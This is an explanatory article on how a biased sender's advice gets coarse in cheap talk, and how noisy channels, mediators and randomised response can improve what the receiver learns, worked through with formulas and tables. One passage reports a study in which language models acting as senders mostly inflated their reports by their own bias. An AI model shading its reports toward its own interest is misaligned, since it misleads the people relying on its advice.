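# How noise and mediators can improve information from a biased sender

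## How a sender's bias makes direct reports coarse

Strategic information transmission is the part of game theory that deals with advice from an interested party. A sender knows a fact that matters for a decision, and a receiver makes the decision with only the sender's report to rely on. If the two want the same decision, the sender can report the fact. If they want somewhat different decisions, the sender has a reason to shade the report and the receiver has a reason to distrust it, so some of the sender's information is lost. Economists have worked out exactly how much is lost when the two talk directly. They have also found, less obviously, that a channel that sometimes scrambles messages, or a mediator who blurs them by a fixed rule, can leave the receiver better informed.

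Nearly all of this work builds on the Crawford–Sobel model. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that a biased sender ends up reporting only a range in which the fact lies, and that the ranges get finer as the sender's and receiver's preferences get closer.

Suppose a client asks a financial adviser what fraction of their savings to put into stocks. The adviser has looked at the client's circumstances and knows the right answer, say 40%. But the adviser earns commission on stocks and would like the client to hold 50%. The adviser would not want 100%, because a client who loses badly will leave. So they agree that a client who should hold few stocks should not hold many, but the adviser always wants the client to hold 10 percentage points more than is right for them.

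Their conversation is cheap talk because the adviser gives up nothing by sending a message, the client cannot check it, and it binds neither of them. An adviser who put their own money into the same portfolio would instead be sending a costly signal. In their 1996 survey of cheap talk, the economists Farrell and Rabin suspected that most information sharing happens without costly signals or prices.

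### The standard model

The fact that only the sender knows is the state, written θ. It lies between 0 and 1, and every value is equally likely. The sender sees θ and sends one message. The receiver hears the message and picks an action a, which can be any number. Then each party bears a loss:

receiver's loss = (a − θ)²

sender's loss = (a − θ − b)²

The receiver wants a to equal θ. The sender wants it to equal θ + b, where the bias b is positive and the same in every state. For the adviser above, b is 0.1. Because the losses are squared errors, one large error causes a greater loss than several small ones that add up to the same distance. Both parties know b and the distribution of θ, but the receiver doesn't know θ itself.

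An equilibrium is a pair of strategies, one for each party, such that neither party could do better by changing only their own. With a squared loss, the receiver's best response to any message is the average of the states in which the sender would have sent it. The meaning of a message therefore depends on when the sender uses it. If the adviser says "60%" whenever the right answer is anywhere above 30%, an experienced client will take it to mean only that the answer is above 30%, and will act on the average, 65%.

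### Why exact reports fail and coarse ones survive

Suppose the client believed every number the adviser gave. An adviser who knew the right answer was 0.4 would say 0.5 and get exactly the action they wanted. A client who knew about the commission would subtract 0.1 from whatever they heard, so the adviser would say 0.6 instead. Whatever discount the receiver applies, the sender gains by adding b on top of it. So for any positive b, however small, there is no equilibrium in which the receiver learns the exact state.

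Some senders do use a fixed markup. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) gave language models the sender's role, and under ordinary prompts the models mostly announced the state plus their bias. A receiver who knows the markup can subtract it and recover θ perfectly. But a fixed markup isn't an equilibrium, because a sender facing that receiver would gain by adding a bit more.

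Coarse reports give the adviser much less reason to exaggerate. Suppose the adviser can say only "few stocks" or "a lot of stocks", and the client responds with 0.15 or 0.65. An adviser who knows that θ is 0.2 would like the client to choose 0.3. "Few stocks" leaves the action 0.15 too low for the adviser, and "a lot of stocks" makes it 0.35 too high, so the adviser truthfully says "few stocks". The adviser can no longer make the small exaggeration that ruined exact reports, and the only exaggeration left would raise the action too far.

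The coarse reports take the form of intervals because the sender picks, from the actions that the available messages lead to, the one closest to θ + b. As θ rises, the sender switches only from lower actions to higher ones, so the states that lead to any one action form an interval. The number of actions is finite because neighboring actions must be at least 2b apart. At the state θ where the sender switches from one action to the next one up, θ + b is halfway between the two. The lower action is an average of states below this θ, so it cannot exceed θ and is at least b below the halfway point. Half the gap is therefore at least b.

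Sobel and Crawford proved the interval result for a broad class of preferences and distributions, well beyond squared losses and a uniform state. The theorem is right, but their proof contained errors that went uncorrected for almost four decades. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, gave a counterexample to some of the proof's statements and supplied a correct proof.

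### How long each interval is

In the standard model the intervals follow from a few lines of algebra. Take two neighbouring intervals, one running from x to y and the other from y to z. The receiver acts on the average state in each, which is the midpoint: (x + y)/2 for the lower interval and (y + z)/2 for the upper. A sender whose state is exactly y, the boundary type, must be indifferent between these two actions. If this sender strictly preferred one of them, so would senders with states slightly to either side, and the boundary would have to move. Indifference means that the boundary type's preferred action lies halfway between the two:

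y + b = ½ · [(x + y)/2 + (y + z)/2]

Multiplying by 4 and rearranging gives

z − y = (y − x) + 4b

Each interval is 4b longer than the one below it. The sender's preferred action at the boundary between two intervals is b above that boundary, so the upper action must be 2b further from it than the lower one. Each action is the midpoint of its interval, so the half-lengths differ by 2b and the whole lengths by 4b.

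This checks only lies that move the receiver to the neighbouring interval. Indifference at every boundary also rules out lies that would move the receiver further, because the receiver's actions rise from interval to interval and the sender's loss is quadratic. *Feedback Design in the Shadow of Strategic Communication* (2026) notes this in its version of the same derivation.

With N intervals, the lengths are ℓ, ℓ + 4b, ℓ + 8b and so on, and they have to add up to 1. The sum is Nℓ + 2N(N − 1)b, so the lowest interval has length

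ℓ = [1 − 2N(N − 1)b] / N

An equilibrium with N intervals exists only if 2N(N − 1)b is below 1, so the largest possible N is the largest integer that meets this condition. The bias b must be below 1/4 for two intervals, 1/12 for three, and 1/24 for four.

When b = 1/10, two intervals are possible because 2 · 2 · 1 · 0.1 = 0.4 is less than 1, but three are not because 2 · 3 · 2 · 0.1 = 1.2 is greater than 1. The lower interval has length (1 − 0.4)/2 = 0.3, so the split is at 0.3 and the receiver's actions are 0.15 and 0.65. When the state is exactly 0.3, the adviser wants 0.4, which is halfway between the two actions.

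Splitting the range at 0.5 would be more informative, but advisers would not keep to that agreement. The client would choose 0.25 or 0.75. Every adviser with a state above 0.4 would want more than 0.5 and so would say "a lot of stocks". A client who realized this would lower the two actions to 0.2 and 0.7, after which advisers with states above 0.35 would say "a lot of stocks". The boundary would move to 0.325 in the next round and eventually converge to 0.3.

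The uneven split is typical. The sender wants a higher action, so a report that the state is low goes against the sender's interest, and the receiver can trust it to be fairly precise. Reports that the state is high are vague. At a bias of 0.01 there are seven intervals, and the highest is more than eleven times as long as the lowest.

### What the receiver loses

When the receiver knows only that the state θ lies in an interval of length ℓ and chooses the midpoint as its action, the average squared error is ℓ²/12, the variance of a uniform distribution of that width. Since θ falls in that interval with probability ℓ, the receiver's expected loss is the sum of ℓ³/12 over all the intervals.

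To turn the sum into a formula, write each length as 1/N plus a deviation. The deviations are spaced 4b apart and lie symmetrically around zero, so they cancel in the sum, and so do their cubes. Only the squares are left, and the result is

expected loss = 1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3

The receiver's loss would be 1/(12N²) if the N intervals were equal, and the extra loss because they are unequal is b²(N² − 1)/3. At b = 1/10 with two intervals, these terms are 25/1200 and 12/1200, for a total loss of 37/1200, or about 0.031. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) uses this case as its benchmark for direct talk. With no information, the receiver would choose 0.5 and lose 1/12, or 100/1200, so having two possible messages removes 63% of the loss.

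The finest possible partition always gives the lowest expected loss. More intervals make 1/(12N²) smaller but make b²(N² − 1)/3, the loss from uneven intervals, larger. Going from N − 1 intervals to N lowers the total exactly when 2N(N − 1)b is below 1, which is also the condition for N intervals to be possible.

Hasani Balyani and colleagues list the finest partition for four values of the bias. The rows below for biases of 0.10 and 0.25 come from the same formulas.

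| Bias b | Intervals | Lengths, from lowest to highest | Receiver's expected loss | Sender's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.023, then 0.04 longer each time, up to 0.263 | 0.0033 | 0.0034 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.010, 0.170, 0.330, 0.490 | 0.0132 | 0.0148 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.013, 0.333, 0.653 | 0.0263 | 0.0327 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.300, 0.700 | 0.0308 | 0.0408 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.260, 0.740 | 0.0352 | 0.0496 |
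| 0.25 | 1 | 1.000 | 0.0833 | 0.1458 |

As the bias b approaches 1/4, the lower of the two remaining intervals shrinks to nothing. When b is 1/4 or more, the only equilibrium is the uninformative one, also called babbling, in which the sender's messages are unrelated to the state, the receiver ignores them, and the expected loss is 1/12. The parties can still have a lot in common at this point. With a bias of 1/4 and a state of 0.1, both would much prefer an action near 0.2 to one near 0.9, but the sender cannot credibly tell the receiver whether the state is low or high.

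### Why both parties rank equilibria alike

Babbling is also an equilibrium at every smaller bias. If the receiver ignores all messages, the sender gains nothing by making them informative, and if the messages are uninformative, the receiver is right to ignore them. There is also an equilibrium for every other number of intervals up to the maximum. A bias of 0.01 allows seven equilibria, so it matters whether the sender and receiver would disagree about which one to play.

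Before the state is known, the sender and receiver rank the equilibria the same way. The receiver's error is e = a − θ. The receiver always acts on the average state given the message, so e averages zero after every message. The sender's loss is (e − b)², which expands to e² − 2be + b². The middle term averages zero, so the sender's expected loss is the receiver's expected loss plus b². Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009) explain this in terms of variance in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation*. The receiver's expected loss is the variance of the state that remains after the message, and the sender's is that variance plus the square of the bias. Since b² is the same in every equilibrium, whatever lowers the receiver's expected loss lowers the sender's by the same amount, which is why researchers usually judge direct talk by its finest partition.

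The agreement holds only before the adviser learns θ. An adviser who knows that θ is 0.4 wants an action of 0.5. Babbling would produce that action, whereas the client chooses 0.65 in the two-interval equilibrium, so this adviser prefers babbling. Averaged over all states, though, babbling is worse for the adviser.

Distrust also hurts the sender. If the sender could commit to reporting θ exactly, the receiver would lose nothing and the sender would lose only b², which is 12/1200 at b = 1/10. In the best equilibrium of direct talk, the sender loses 49/1200. Both would gain from honesty, but the sender can't commit to it in cheap talk, because after seeing θ, the sender would benefit from misleading a receiver who believed the report.

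The derivation assumes that the sender sends a single message and the receiver hears it exactly. Goltsman and colleagues point out that the limit to one message matters for the result, and Blume and colleagues found that random errors in transmission can improve on that result. How far below 37/1200 can the receiver's loss go if only the channel between sender and receiver changes, and the bias and both loss functions stay the same?

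## Why garbling a message can make honesty pay

A less reliable channel can leave the receiver better informed because it changes what the sender is willing to report. If a message might be lost or garbled, an honest report reveals less, so a sender who would otherwise mislead the receiver may prefer to tell the truth. This can happen even when there are only two possible states.

### The messenger pigeon

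The best-known example comes from Roger Myerson's 1991 textbook *Game Theory*. A sender knows whether the state is A or B, which are equally likely, and a receiver chooses action X, Y or Z. The sender can communicate only by releasing a messenger pigeon or keeping it at home. Myerson used the example again in *Communication, correlated equilibria and incentive compatibility* (1994), and *An Example Where Imperfect Message Transmission Helps* (2007) lists the payoffs. Each cell gives the sender's payoff first, then the receiver's.

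| State | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 3 | 0, 2 | −1, 0 |
| B | 1, 0 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |

The receiver wants X in state A and Z in state B. Without information, the receiver does best with the safe choice, Y, which gives it 2, while X and Z give 1.5 on average. In state A, the sender would like the receiver to know the state, because X is the sender's favourite action too. In state B, the sender would rather the receiver not know, because Y gives the sender 2 and Z gives it 0.

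Suppose first that the pigeon always arrives. If the sender released it only in state A, its absence would prove that the state is B, and the receiver would choose Z. A sender in state B would therefore release the pigeon too, to get 1 from X. But if the sender releases it in both states, the receiver learns nothing from its arrival and goes back to Y. A more elaborate code would not help. In state A the sender always picks the message with the most favourable response, so a message with a worse response could come only from state B. The receiver would respond to it with Z, and the sender would stop using it.

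Now suppose that half of all pigeons get lost. The sender releases the pigeon in state A and keeps it at home in state B. If it arrives, the receiver knows that the state is A and chooses X. If it doesn't, the receiver can't tell whether the sender kept it or it got lost. The pigeon never arrives in state B and fails to arrive half the time in state A, so when it doesn't arrive, the probability of A is 1/3. At that probability, Y and Z both give the receiver 2 and X gives 1, so the receiver is willing to choose Y.

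The sender has no reason to depart from this plan. In state A, releasing the pigeon gives the sender an even chance of 2 or 0, which is better than the certain 0 from keeping it. In state B, keeping it gives the sender 2, and releasing it would lower the average to 1.5 because the receiver would sometimes choose X. The receiver's expected payoff rises from 2 to 2.25 and the sender's from 1 to 1.5.

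Lost pigeons protect the sender in state B, who can always pass for a sender whose pigeon never arrived. But they also make the receiver miss half of the cases of state A. The plan would fail if pigeons arrived more than half the time. When no pigeon came, the receiver would then put the probability of A below 1/3 and switch to Z, so the sender in state B would start releasing pigeons. If pigeons arrived less than half the time, the plan would still work, but the gains would be smaller. When the probability of arrival p is at most 1/2, the receiver gets 2 + p/2 and the sender gets 1 + p.

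So the best pigeon for this plan leaves the receiver indifferent between Y and Z. In *Mediated Talk*, Blume, Lai and Lim (2019) found the same kind of indifference at the optimum of a similar game, and chose a noisier rule for their laboratory experiment to avoid it.

Françoise Forges gave an example of helpful noise in *Correlated equilibria in a class of repeated games with incomplete information* (1985), before the Myerson textbook that Blume and colleagues credited in *Noisy talk* with the first discussion of the idea. Her "noisy channel" is a device that takes the informed player's report of the state and sends the other player an action to take, drawn at random by a rule that depends on the report. Direct talk has no effect on the receiver's action in the example, but both players can gain from the device. Forges (2019), in *Games with incomplete information*, adds that the players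 could not reach the same outcome without the device even if they talked back and forth for as long as they liked. Myerson (1987), in *Incentive Constraints and Optimal Communication Systems*, presented another early case, due to Joseph Farrell, in which no substantive communication is possible without some noise.

### A mediator who sometimes passes on the wrong message

In the pigeon game the sender is happy to reveal one of the two states. Garbling can also help a sender who doesn't want the receiver to be certain of either. Blume, Lai and Lim (2024), in *Mediated Talk*, an encyclopedia entry, give a game with two equally likely states and five actions:

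| State | a1 | a2 | a3 | a4 | a5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | 0, 10 | 1, 0 | 5, 9 | 3, 4 | 2, 7 |
| s2 | 1, 0 | 0, 10 | 3, 4 | 5, 9 | 2, 7 |

The receiver's choice depends on how likely s1 seems. If its probability is p, then a1 gives the receiver 10p on average, a3 gives 4 + 5p, and a5 always gives 7. The receiver chooses a5 when p is between 40% and 60%, a3 when it is between 60% and 80%, and a1 when it is above 80%. Below 40% the pattern is the same, with a4 in place of a3 and a2 in place of a1. The sender gets the most when the receiver thinks the true state is more likely but isn't sure of it. In state s1, for example, a3 gives the sender 5 and a1 gives nothing.

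Without communication, the receiver chooses a5 and gets 7, and the sender gets 2. If the sender always reported the state truthfully, the receiver would choose a1 in s1 and a2 in s2. The receiver would then get 10 and the sender 0. The sender could get 1 by reporting the wrong state, so full honesty is not an equilibrium.

Now the sender reports to a neutral mediator instead. With probability 1/3 the mediator forwards the report. Otherwise the mediator sends one of the two messages, chosen with equal probability. A truthful report of s1 therefore reaches the receiver as "s1" with probability 1/3 + (2/3)(1/2) = 2/3.

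If the sender is truthful, a receiver who hears "s1" thinks that s1 has probability 2/3. The receiver's average payoffs are then:

- a1: 6.67
- a2: 3.33
- a3: 7.33
- a4: 5.67
- a5: 7

The best response is a3, and by symmetry it is a4 after "s2".

A truthful sender in state s1 thus gets a3 two-thirds of the time and a4 otherwise, for an average payoff of (2/3)·5 + (1/3)·3 = 4.33. Lying reverses these odds and gives 3.67, so telling the truth is now strictly better. Compared with no communication, the receiver's payoff rises from 7 to 7.33 and the sender's from 2 to 4.33.

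This works even if the sender places no value on honesty. The mediator's errors keep the receiver from becoming sure enough to choose a1 or a2, the actions that made honesty bad for the sender. With those actions ruled out, the sender and the receiver agree that a3 suits s1 better than a4.

A forwarding probability of 1/3 is also lower than it needs to be. A mediator who forwarded the report 60% of the time would deliver the right message 80% of the time. The receiver would still be willing to choose a3 or a4 and would get 8 on average, while the sender would get 4.6. If the messages were any more accurate, the receiver would choose a1 or a2 and the sender would go back to lying. If the mediator forwarded less than 20% of reports, the messages would be so unreliable that the receiver would stay with a5.

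### Why the sender cannot do the garbling alone

The sender can't replace the mediator by rolling a die and deliberately sending the wrong message a third of the time. If the receiver trusted the sender to do this, the receiver would hold the same beliefs as before and choose the same actions, and both would gain. But the sender knows the state when the die lands. In state s1, the right message leads to a3 and gives the sender a payoff of 5, while the wrong one leads to a4 and a payoff of 3. When the die selects the wrong message, the sender would rather ignore it. The receiver can't see the die and has to expect this, so the messages would again reveal the state, and honesty would fail as it did in direct talk.

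The mediator makes errors after the sender has chosen, and the sender cannot undo them. This is why Blume and colleagues compare relying on a mediator to being able to commit to a randomised strategy.

Forges points out that in direct talk, a sender will randomise between two messages only if both give the same payoff. The five-action game has such an equilibrium, but it is a poor one for the sender. Suppose the sender tells the truth 80% of the time. The receiver is then indifferent between a1 and a3 after "s1", and between a2 and a4 after "s2". If the receiver chooses a1 after "s1" and a2 after "s2" two-thirds of the time, the sender gets 5/3 from either message in either state and is willing to randomise.

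The receiver gets 8 in this equilibrium, more than the 7.33 from the mediator who forwards a third of the reports. The rise from 7 to 7.33 is therefore a gain over silence but not over every kind of direct talk. The sender gets only 1.67, less than from no communication, because the receiver has to choose the sender's least favourite actions often enough to remove the temptation to be fully honest. The mediator who is right 80% of the time gives the receiver the same 8 without this punishment, and the sender gets 4.6. The pigeon game has no informative equilibrium of direct talk, so noise in that game leaves both parties better off than any direct talk could.

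### How mediation differs from Bayesian persuasion

Economists also study a sender with much more power to commit. In Bayesian persuasion, a model Kamenica and Gentzkow introduced in 2011, the sender chooses a rule for turning states into messages before learning the state, and must follow it whatever the state turns out to be. A company that designs a product test and has to publish the result is in this position. Because the sender cannot lie, the rule doesn't have to give the sender a reason to be honest.

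A mediator gives the sender less than this. In *Lecture 4* of an MIT course on game theory, Wolitzky (2024) describes mediated communication as a case in which the sender commits to the design of a noisy channel but then chooses what to put into it. The sender knows the state when choosing, so the channel has to make truthful reports worthwhile.

Forges compares the arrangements in an example by Andrés Salamanca. State 1 has probability 2/5 and state 2 has probability 3/5, and the sender has the same preferences in both:

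| State | j1 | j2 | j3 | j4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 0 | 0, 3 | 3, 4 | 1, 5 |
| 2 | 2, 5 | 0, 4 | 3, 3 | 1, 0 |

As state 1 becomes more likely, the receiver's best action moves from j1 to j4, switching at probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4. With no information, the receiver chooses j2, which is the worst action for the sender.

Under persuasion, the sender can set up a test that always returns "1" in state 1 and returns "1" two-thirds of the time in state 2. After "1" the two states are equally likely, so the receiver is willing to choose j3. After "2" the receiver chooses j1. The sender gets 3 with probability 80% and 2 with probability 20%, or 2.8 on average.

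A sender who already knew the state and talked directly would always say "1" to get j3. To prevent this, the receiver has to respond to "1" with j3 only two-thirds of the time and with j2 otherwise. Both messages then give the sender an expected payoff of 2, so the sender is willing to use them at the same rates as the test.

The mediator instead recommends j3 with probability 3/4 and j4 with probability 1/4 after a report of state 1. After a report of state 2, it recommends j1 or j3 with equal probability. Either report gives the sender a payoff of 2.5, so the sender gains nothing by lying. The receiver is willing to follow every recommendation because j4 comes only in state 1, j1 comes only in state 2, and the two states are equally likely after j3.

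| Arrangement | Sender's payoff | Receiver's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| No communication | 0 | 3.6 |
| Direct talk | 2 | 3.8 |
| Neutral mediator | 2.5 | 4.1 |
| Bayesian persuasion | 2.8 | 3.8 |

Each row with communication shows the best scheme for the sender. Forges prints 3.93 for the receiver under direct talk, but the payoffs work out to 3.8. The receiver's beliefs are the same as under persuasion. More commitment always helps the sender here, but the receiver does best with the mediator. Under persuasion, the sender can reveal only as much as is most useful to it. The mediator has to keep the sender honest, and in this example does so by sometimes recommending j4, an action the sender dislikes and the receiver takes only when state 1 is very likely.

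### Randomised response

Survey researchers used garbling well before game theorists did. In 1965 the statistician Stanley Warner proposed a method called randomised response for asking about sensitive matters such as drug use, tax evasion or theft from an employer. In the version that Blume and colleagues describe, the respondent rolls a die in private. If it lands on 1 to 4, they should answer the question "Do you have the sensitive trait?" If it lands on 5 or 6, they should answer the opposite question, whether they are free of the trait. The interviewer hears "yes" or "no" without knowing which question the respondent answered.

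If everyone is truthful, people with the trait say "yes" two-thirds of the time and everyone else says it a third of the time. The share of people with the trait is then three times the share of "yes" answers, minus 1. If 40% say "yes", for example, 20% have the trait. No single answer reveals whether the respondent has the trait. In this example, a "yes" raises the probability that they do from 20% to 33%, and a "no" lowers it to 11%.

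But the respondent rolls the die and also gives the answer, so nothing enforces the rule. A "yes" still looks worse than a "no", so a respondent who cares only about appearances will say "no" whatever the die shows. Lars Ljungqvist's 1993 model therefore adds a psychological reward for answering truthfully, which respondents weigh against the loss they suffer when others think them more likely to have the trait. The survey designer looks for the most informative procedure under which the reward still outweighs the loss.

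Suppose that the loss is proportional to the probability that others assign to the trait. If everyone answered a direct question truthfully, a "yes" would raise that probability by 100 percentage points compared with a "no". With the die and a trait that 20% of people have, the difference is only 22 points. A respondent who would accept a rise of up to 50 points to avoid lying would therefore lie when asked directly but tell the truth with the die. If five faces of the die led to the sensitive question instead of four, truthful answers would be more informative, but the difference would grow to 51 points and this respondent would start lying.

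Blume and colleagues point out that answers in such a survey are costly signals, not cheap talk, because a respondent who lies forfeits the reward. A mediator could not replace the reward. If all respondents want to seem as unlikely as possible to have the trait, they will all submit whichever report makes the trait seem less likely, however much the mediator garbles it. The pigeon example and the five-action game avoid this problem because the sender's preferences over the receiver's actions differ between the states.

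Even with the reward, honesty is only one of the possible equilibria. Blume and colleagues note that in others, respondents tell the truth only part of the time, so an estimate that assumes full honesty will be wrong. If people with the trait said "no" half the time when the die required them to admit it, and everyone else followed the rules, the share of "yes" answers in the example would fall from 40% to 33%. The formula would then give an estimate of zero for the share of people with the trait.

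## Noise added to the channel

In the two-state games, the amount of noise was matched to the payoffs. In *Noisy talk*, Blume and colleagues found that ordinary transmission errors can also help in the standard model, when the channel treats all messages alike. A small error rate helps at almost every bias, provided that the sender and receiver use their messages in a particular way.

### A channel that scrambles some messages

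The sender sees θ and sends a message, which is any number between 0 and 1. With probability ε the channel replaces the message with a random number between 0 and 1, and the receiver can't tell when this happens. Otherwise the message arrives as sent. Both parties know ε, and their loss functions are the same as in direct talk.

The noise doesn't change how the sender compares messages, because every message has the same risk of error and the same consequences if an error occurs. The sender still picks the message whose response is closest to θ + b. By contrast, *Pitfall of Precision in Noisy Signaling* finds that when signals are costly, noisier evaluation discourages people, especially unqualified ones, from signalling at all, as the 2026 paper explains in comparing its result with earlier work. In noisy cheap talk, the whole effect comes through the receiver. When a message might be an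 error, the receiver allows for the possibility that it means nothing by moving the action towards 0.5.

The sender always wants a higher action than the receiver does, so when noise raises the receiver's response to a low report, honesty becomes more attractive to a sender whose state is low. But noise also lowers the response to a high report, moving it further from what the sender wants. Ideally, then, errors would cast doubt only on low reports.

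### Making every error look like a low report

The parties can arrange this by choosing how many messages to use for each report. In direct talk, the client would learn the same thing whether the adviser had one phrase for "few stocks" or a thousand. But if errors produce a random phrase, and a thousand phrases mean "few stocks" while only one means "a lot of stocks", nearly every error will look like advice to hold few stocks.

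Blume and colleagues extend this idea to its limit with a scheme they call front-loading. It divides the states into N intervals and reserves one message for each interval except the lowest. A sender whose state is in the lowest interval picks at random from all the other messages. Because there are infinitely many numbers between 0 and 1, a random draw has zero probability of landing on one of the N − 1 reserved messages.

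A receiver who hears a reserved message therefore knows that it is genuine and chooses the midpoint of its interval, as in direct talk. Any other message could be either a genuine low report or an error. If the lowest interval runs from 0 to θ₁, the best response to such a message is

a₁ = [(1 − ε)θ₁ · θ₁/2 + ε · 1/2] / [(1 − ε)θ₁ + ε]

The receiver's action after a low report is an average of θ₁/2, the right action if the report is genuine, and 1/2, the right action if it is an error, weighted by how often each occurs. A sender in the lowest interval faces no risk from the noise, because a scrambled low report still looks like a low report, but senders with higher states are sometimes misunderstood.

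### One error in 126 messages

At a bias of 1/10, direct talk allows only two intervals, split at 0.3, and the receiver's expected loss is 37/1200. But if the channel scrambles one message in 126, there is an equilibrium with three intervals, divided at 0.04 and 0.32. Out of 126 messages, the receiver will on average hear the following:

| Message heard | How often | Receiver's action | Average squared error |
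|---|---|---|---|
| Any unreserved message | 6 (5 genuine, 1 error) | 0.10 | 0.0460 |
| Reserved for 0.04 to 0.32 | 35 | 0.18 | 0.0065 |
| Reserved for 0.32 to 1 | 85 | 0.66 | 0.0385 |

On average, five of every six unreserved messages are genuine low reports and one is an error. The average state is 0.02 for the genuine reports and 0.5 for the error, so the best response to an unreserved message is (5 · 0.02 + 0.5)/6 = 0.10.

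The sender is indifferent at both boundaries, as equilibrium requires. With a state of 0.04, the sender wants an action of 0.14, which is halfway between 0.10 and 0.18. With a state of 0.32, the sender wants 0.42, which is halfway between 0.18 and 0.66.

Without noise, the first of these checks would fail. The receiver would respond to a low report with 0.02, which is 0.12 below the action that a sender at 0.04 prefers. The middle report would lead to an action only 0.04 above it, so the sender would exaggerate. One error in 126 messages is enough to raise the response to a low report from 0.02 to 0.10, because genuine low reports are also rare.

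Weighting the errors in the table by how often they occur gives the receiver an expected loss of 0.0300, or 36/1200. As in direct talk, the sender's expected loss is the receiver's plus b², so it also falls, from 49/1200 to 48/1200.

### What the noise gains and what it costs

Blume and colleagues split the change in the receiver's loss into three parts.

| Effect | Change in the receiver's expected loss |
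|---|---|
| Strategic effect | −0.0028 |
| Direct effect | +0.0004 |
| Distortion effect | +0.0015 |
| Total | −0.0008 |

(The parts don't quite add up to the total because of rounding. The paper reports payoffs instead of losses, so its signs are reversed.)

The strategic effect is the gain from the sender's better reports. If the sender used the three intervals but every message arrived intact, the loss would be 0.0280 instead of 0.0308. About 85% of this gain comes from the top interval, even though it shrinks only from 0.70 to 0.68. An interval's contribution to the loss grows with the cube of its length, so shortening the longest interval slightly reduces the loss a lot.

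The direct effect of noise is that errors destroy information. If the receiver knew which messages had been scrambled, they would choose 0.5 in those cases and lose 1/12 on average. With one error in 126 messages, this adds 0.0004 to their overall average loss.

The distortion effect arises because the receiver does not know whether an unreserved message is a genuine low report or an error. The receiver therefore chooses 0.10 after every such message, although 0.02 would be better after a genuine low report and 0.5 after an error. Most of the loss comes from the errors, since 0.10 is much further from 0.5 than from 0.02.

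The better reports are possible only because the channel doesn't flag its errors. If it did, the receiver would again respond to a genuine low report with 0.02, and the sender would go back to exaggerating. At best, the parties would then use the two intervals of direct talk and lose the flagged messages, for an expected loss of 37.5/1200. This loss is larger than with a perfect channel, whereas the same error rate without flags makes the loss smaller.

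### Which biases noise can help with

More generally, for almost every bias b below 1/2, any low enough error rate allows an equilibrium that both parties prefer to every equilibrium of direct talk. The exceptions are b = 1/(2N²) for whole numbers N above 1, which gives 1/8, 1/18, 1/32 and so on.

Noise can help by adding an interval or by lengthening one. At b = 0.10 it adds a third interval at the bottom. As the error rate falls to zero, this interval shrinks to nothing, leaving the two intervals of direct talk. At b = 0.08 direct talk already allows three intervals, but the lowest is only 0.013 long. The best amount of noise lengthens it to 0.072 and shortens the other two.

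*The art of brevity* (Alonso and Rantakari, 2022) gives an intuition for these exceptions based on the receiver's lowest action. A sender whose state is 0 wants an action of b, and in the standard model the receiver does best when this sender gets that action. At b = 0.08, the lowest action in direct talk is 0.007, which is too low, and noise raises it. At b = 0.10, the lowest action in direct talk is 0.15, which is above the 0.10 that a sender at 0 wants. The receiver could then gain from a lower action for the lowest states, and the noisy channel allows one at 0.10.

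At b = 1/8, direct talk splits the states into two intervals at 1/4. The lowest action is therefore 1/8, which already equals b, and noise can only do harm. The same happens at b = 1/18 with three intervals and at b = 1/32 with four.

When the bias is between 1/4 and 1/2, direct talk conveys nothing, but noise makes some communication possible at any error rate strictly between 0 and 1. Suppose the bias is 0.3 and the sender could send a perfectly reliable message that θ was close to 0. The receiver would respond to that message with an action near 0, and to any other message with an action near 0.5. A sender at 0 wants an action of 0.3, which is closer to 0.5 than to 0, so even this sender would prefer the other message and no one would report a low state.

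When the channel scrambles 13.5% of messages, the sender with front-loading gives a low report if the state is below 0.133. The receiver responds to a low report with 0.30 and to a high report with 0.567. The receiver's expected loss is 0.070, compared with 0.083 with no information. When the channel scrambles only 1% of messages, the sender gives a low report if the state is below 0.028, and the receiver's expected loss is 0.078.

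Noise can't help when the bias is 1/2 or more. Blume and colleagues show that under broader assumptions about preferences than those of the standard model, noise still allows communication at some biases that are just too high for direct talk. This makes the receiver better off, but the sender is no longer guaranteed to benefit.

### The best error rate

At a bias of 1/10, the receiver's expected loss under front-loading with three intervals depends on the length of the lowest interval:

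expected loss = (1.48 − 2θ₁ + 25θ₁²)/48

When θ₁ is 0, the loss is 37/1200, the same as with direct talk. It falls to a minimum of 36/1200 at θ₁ = 0.04 and is back at 37/1200 by θ₁ = 0.08. A longer lowest interval requires more noise, and a length of 0.08 requires about one error in 41 messages. If the channel makes more errors than that, this scheme is worse than direct talk.

To find the best error rate for any bias below 1/2, let N be the smallest whole number for which 2bN² is at least 1. This is the number of intervals in the best scheme, and the best error rate is

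ε* = (1 − 2b(N − 1)²)(2bN² − 1) / [4N(N − 1)(1 − b − b²N(N − 1))]

At b = 1/10, N is 3, because 2bN² is 0.8 for N = 2 and 1.8 for N = 3. The numerator is 0.2 · 0.8 = 0.16 and the denominator is 24 · 0.84 = 20.16, so ε* = 1/126, the error rate in the example.

| Bias b | Intervals in direct talk | Intervals with the best noise | Best error rate ε* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 8 | 0.0025% |
| 0.04 | 4 | 4 | 0.17% |
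| 0.08 | 3 | 3 | 0.75% |
| 0.10 | 2 | 3 | 0.79% |
| 0.12 | 2 | 3 | 0.24% |
| 0.125 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 2 | 6.3% |
| 0.30 | 1 | 2 | 13.5% |

As the bias increases, the best error rate returns to zero at each exception and then rises again. Above 1/8, it climbs towards 25% as b approaches 1/2. Someone designing a channel for a bias of 0.10 would have to know the bias quite precisely, because the same channel used at a bias of 0.125 would do slightly worse than no noise.

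With the best error rate, the receiver's expected loss is b(1 − b)/3. Goltsman and colleagues proved that no neutral mediator can achieve a lower loss. Random errors, used with the right coding, therefore do as well as a mediator who can tailor a recommendation to every report.

Blume and colleagues could find the best equilibrium only when the error rate is free to vary. For a channel with a given error rate, they don't know which equilibrium is best, even among those with a fixed number of intervals.

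### Lost messages and uneven error rates

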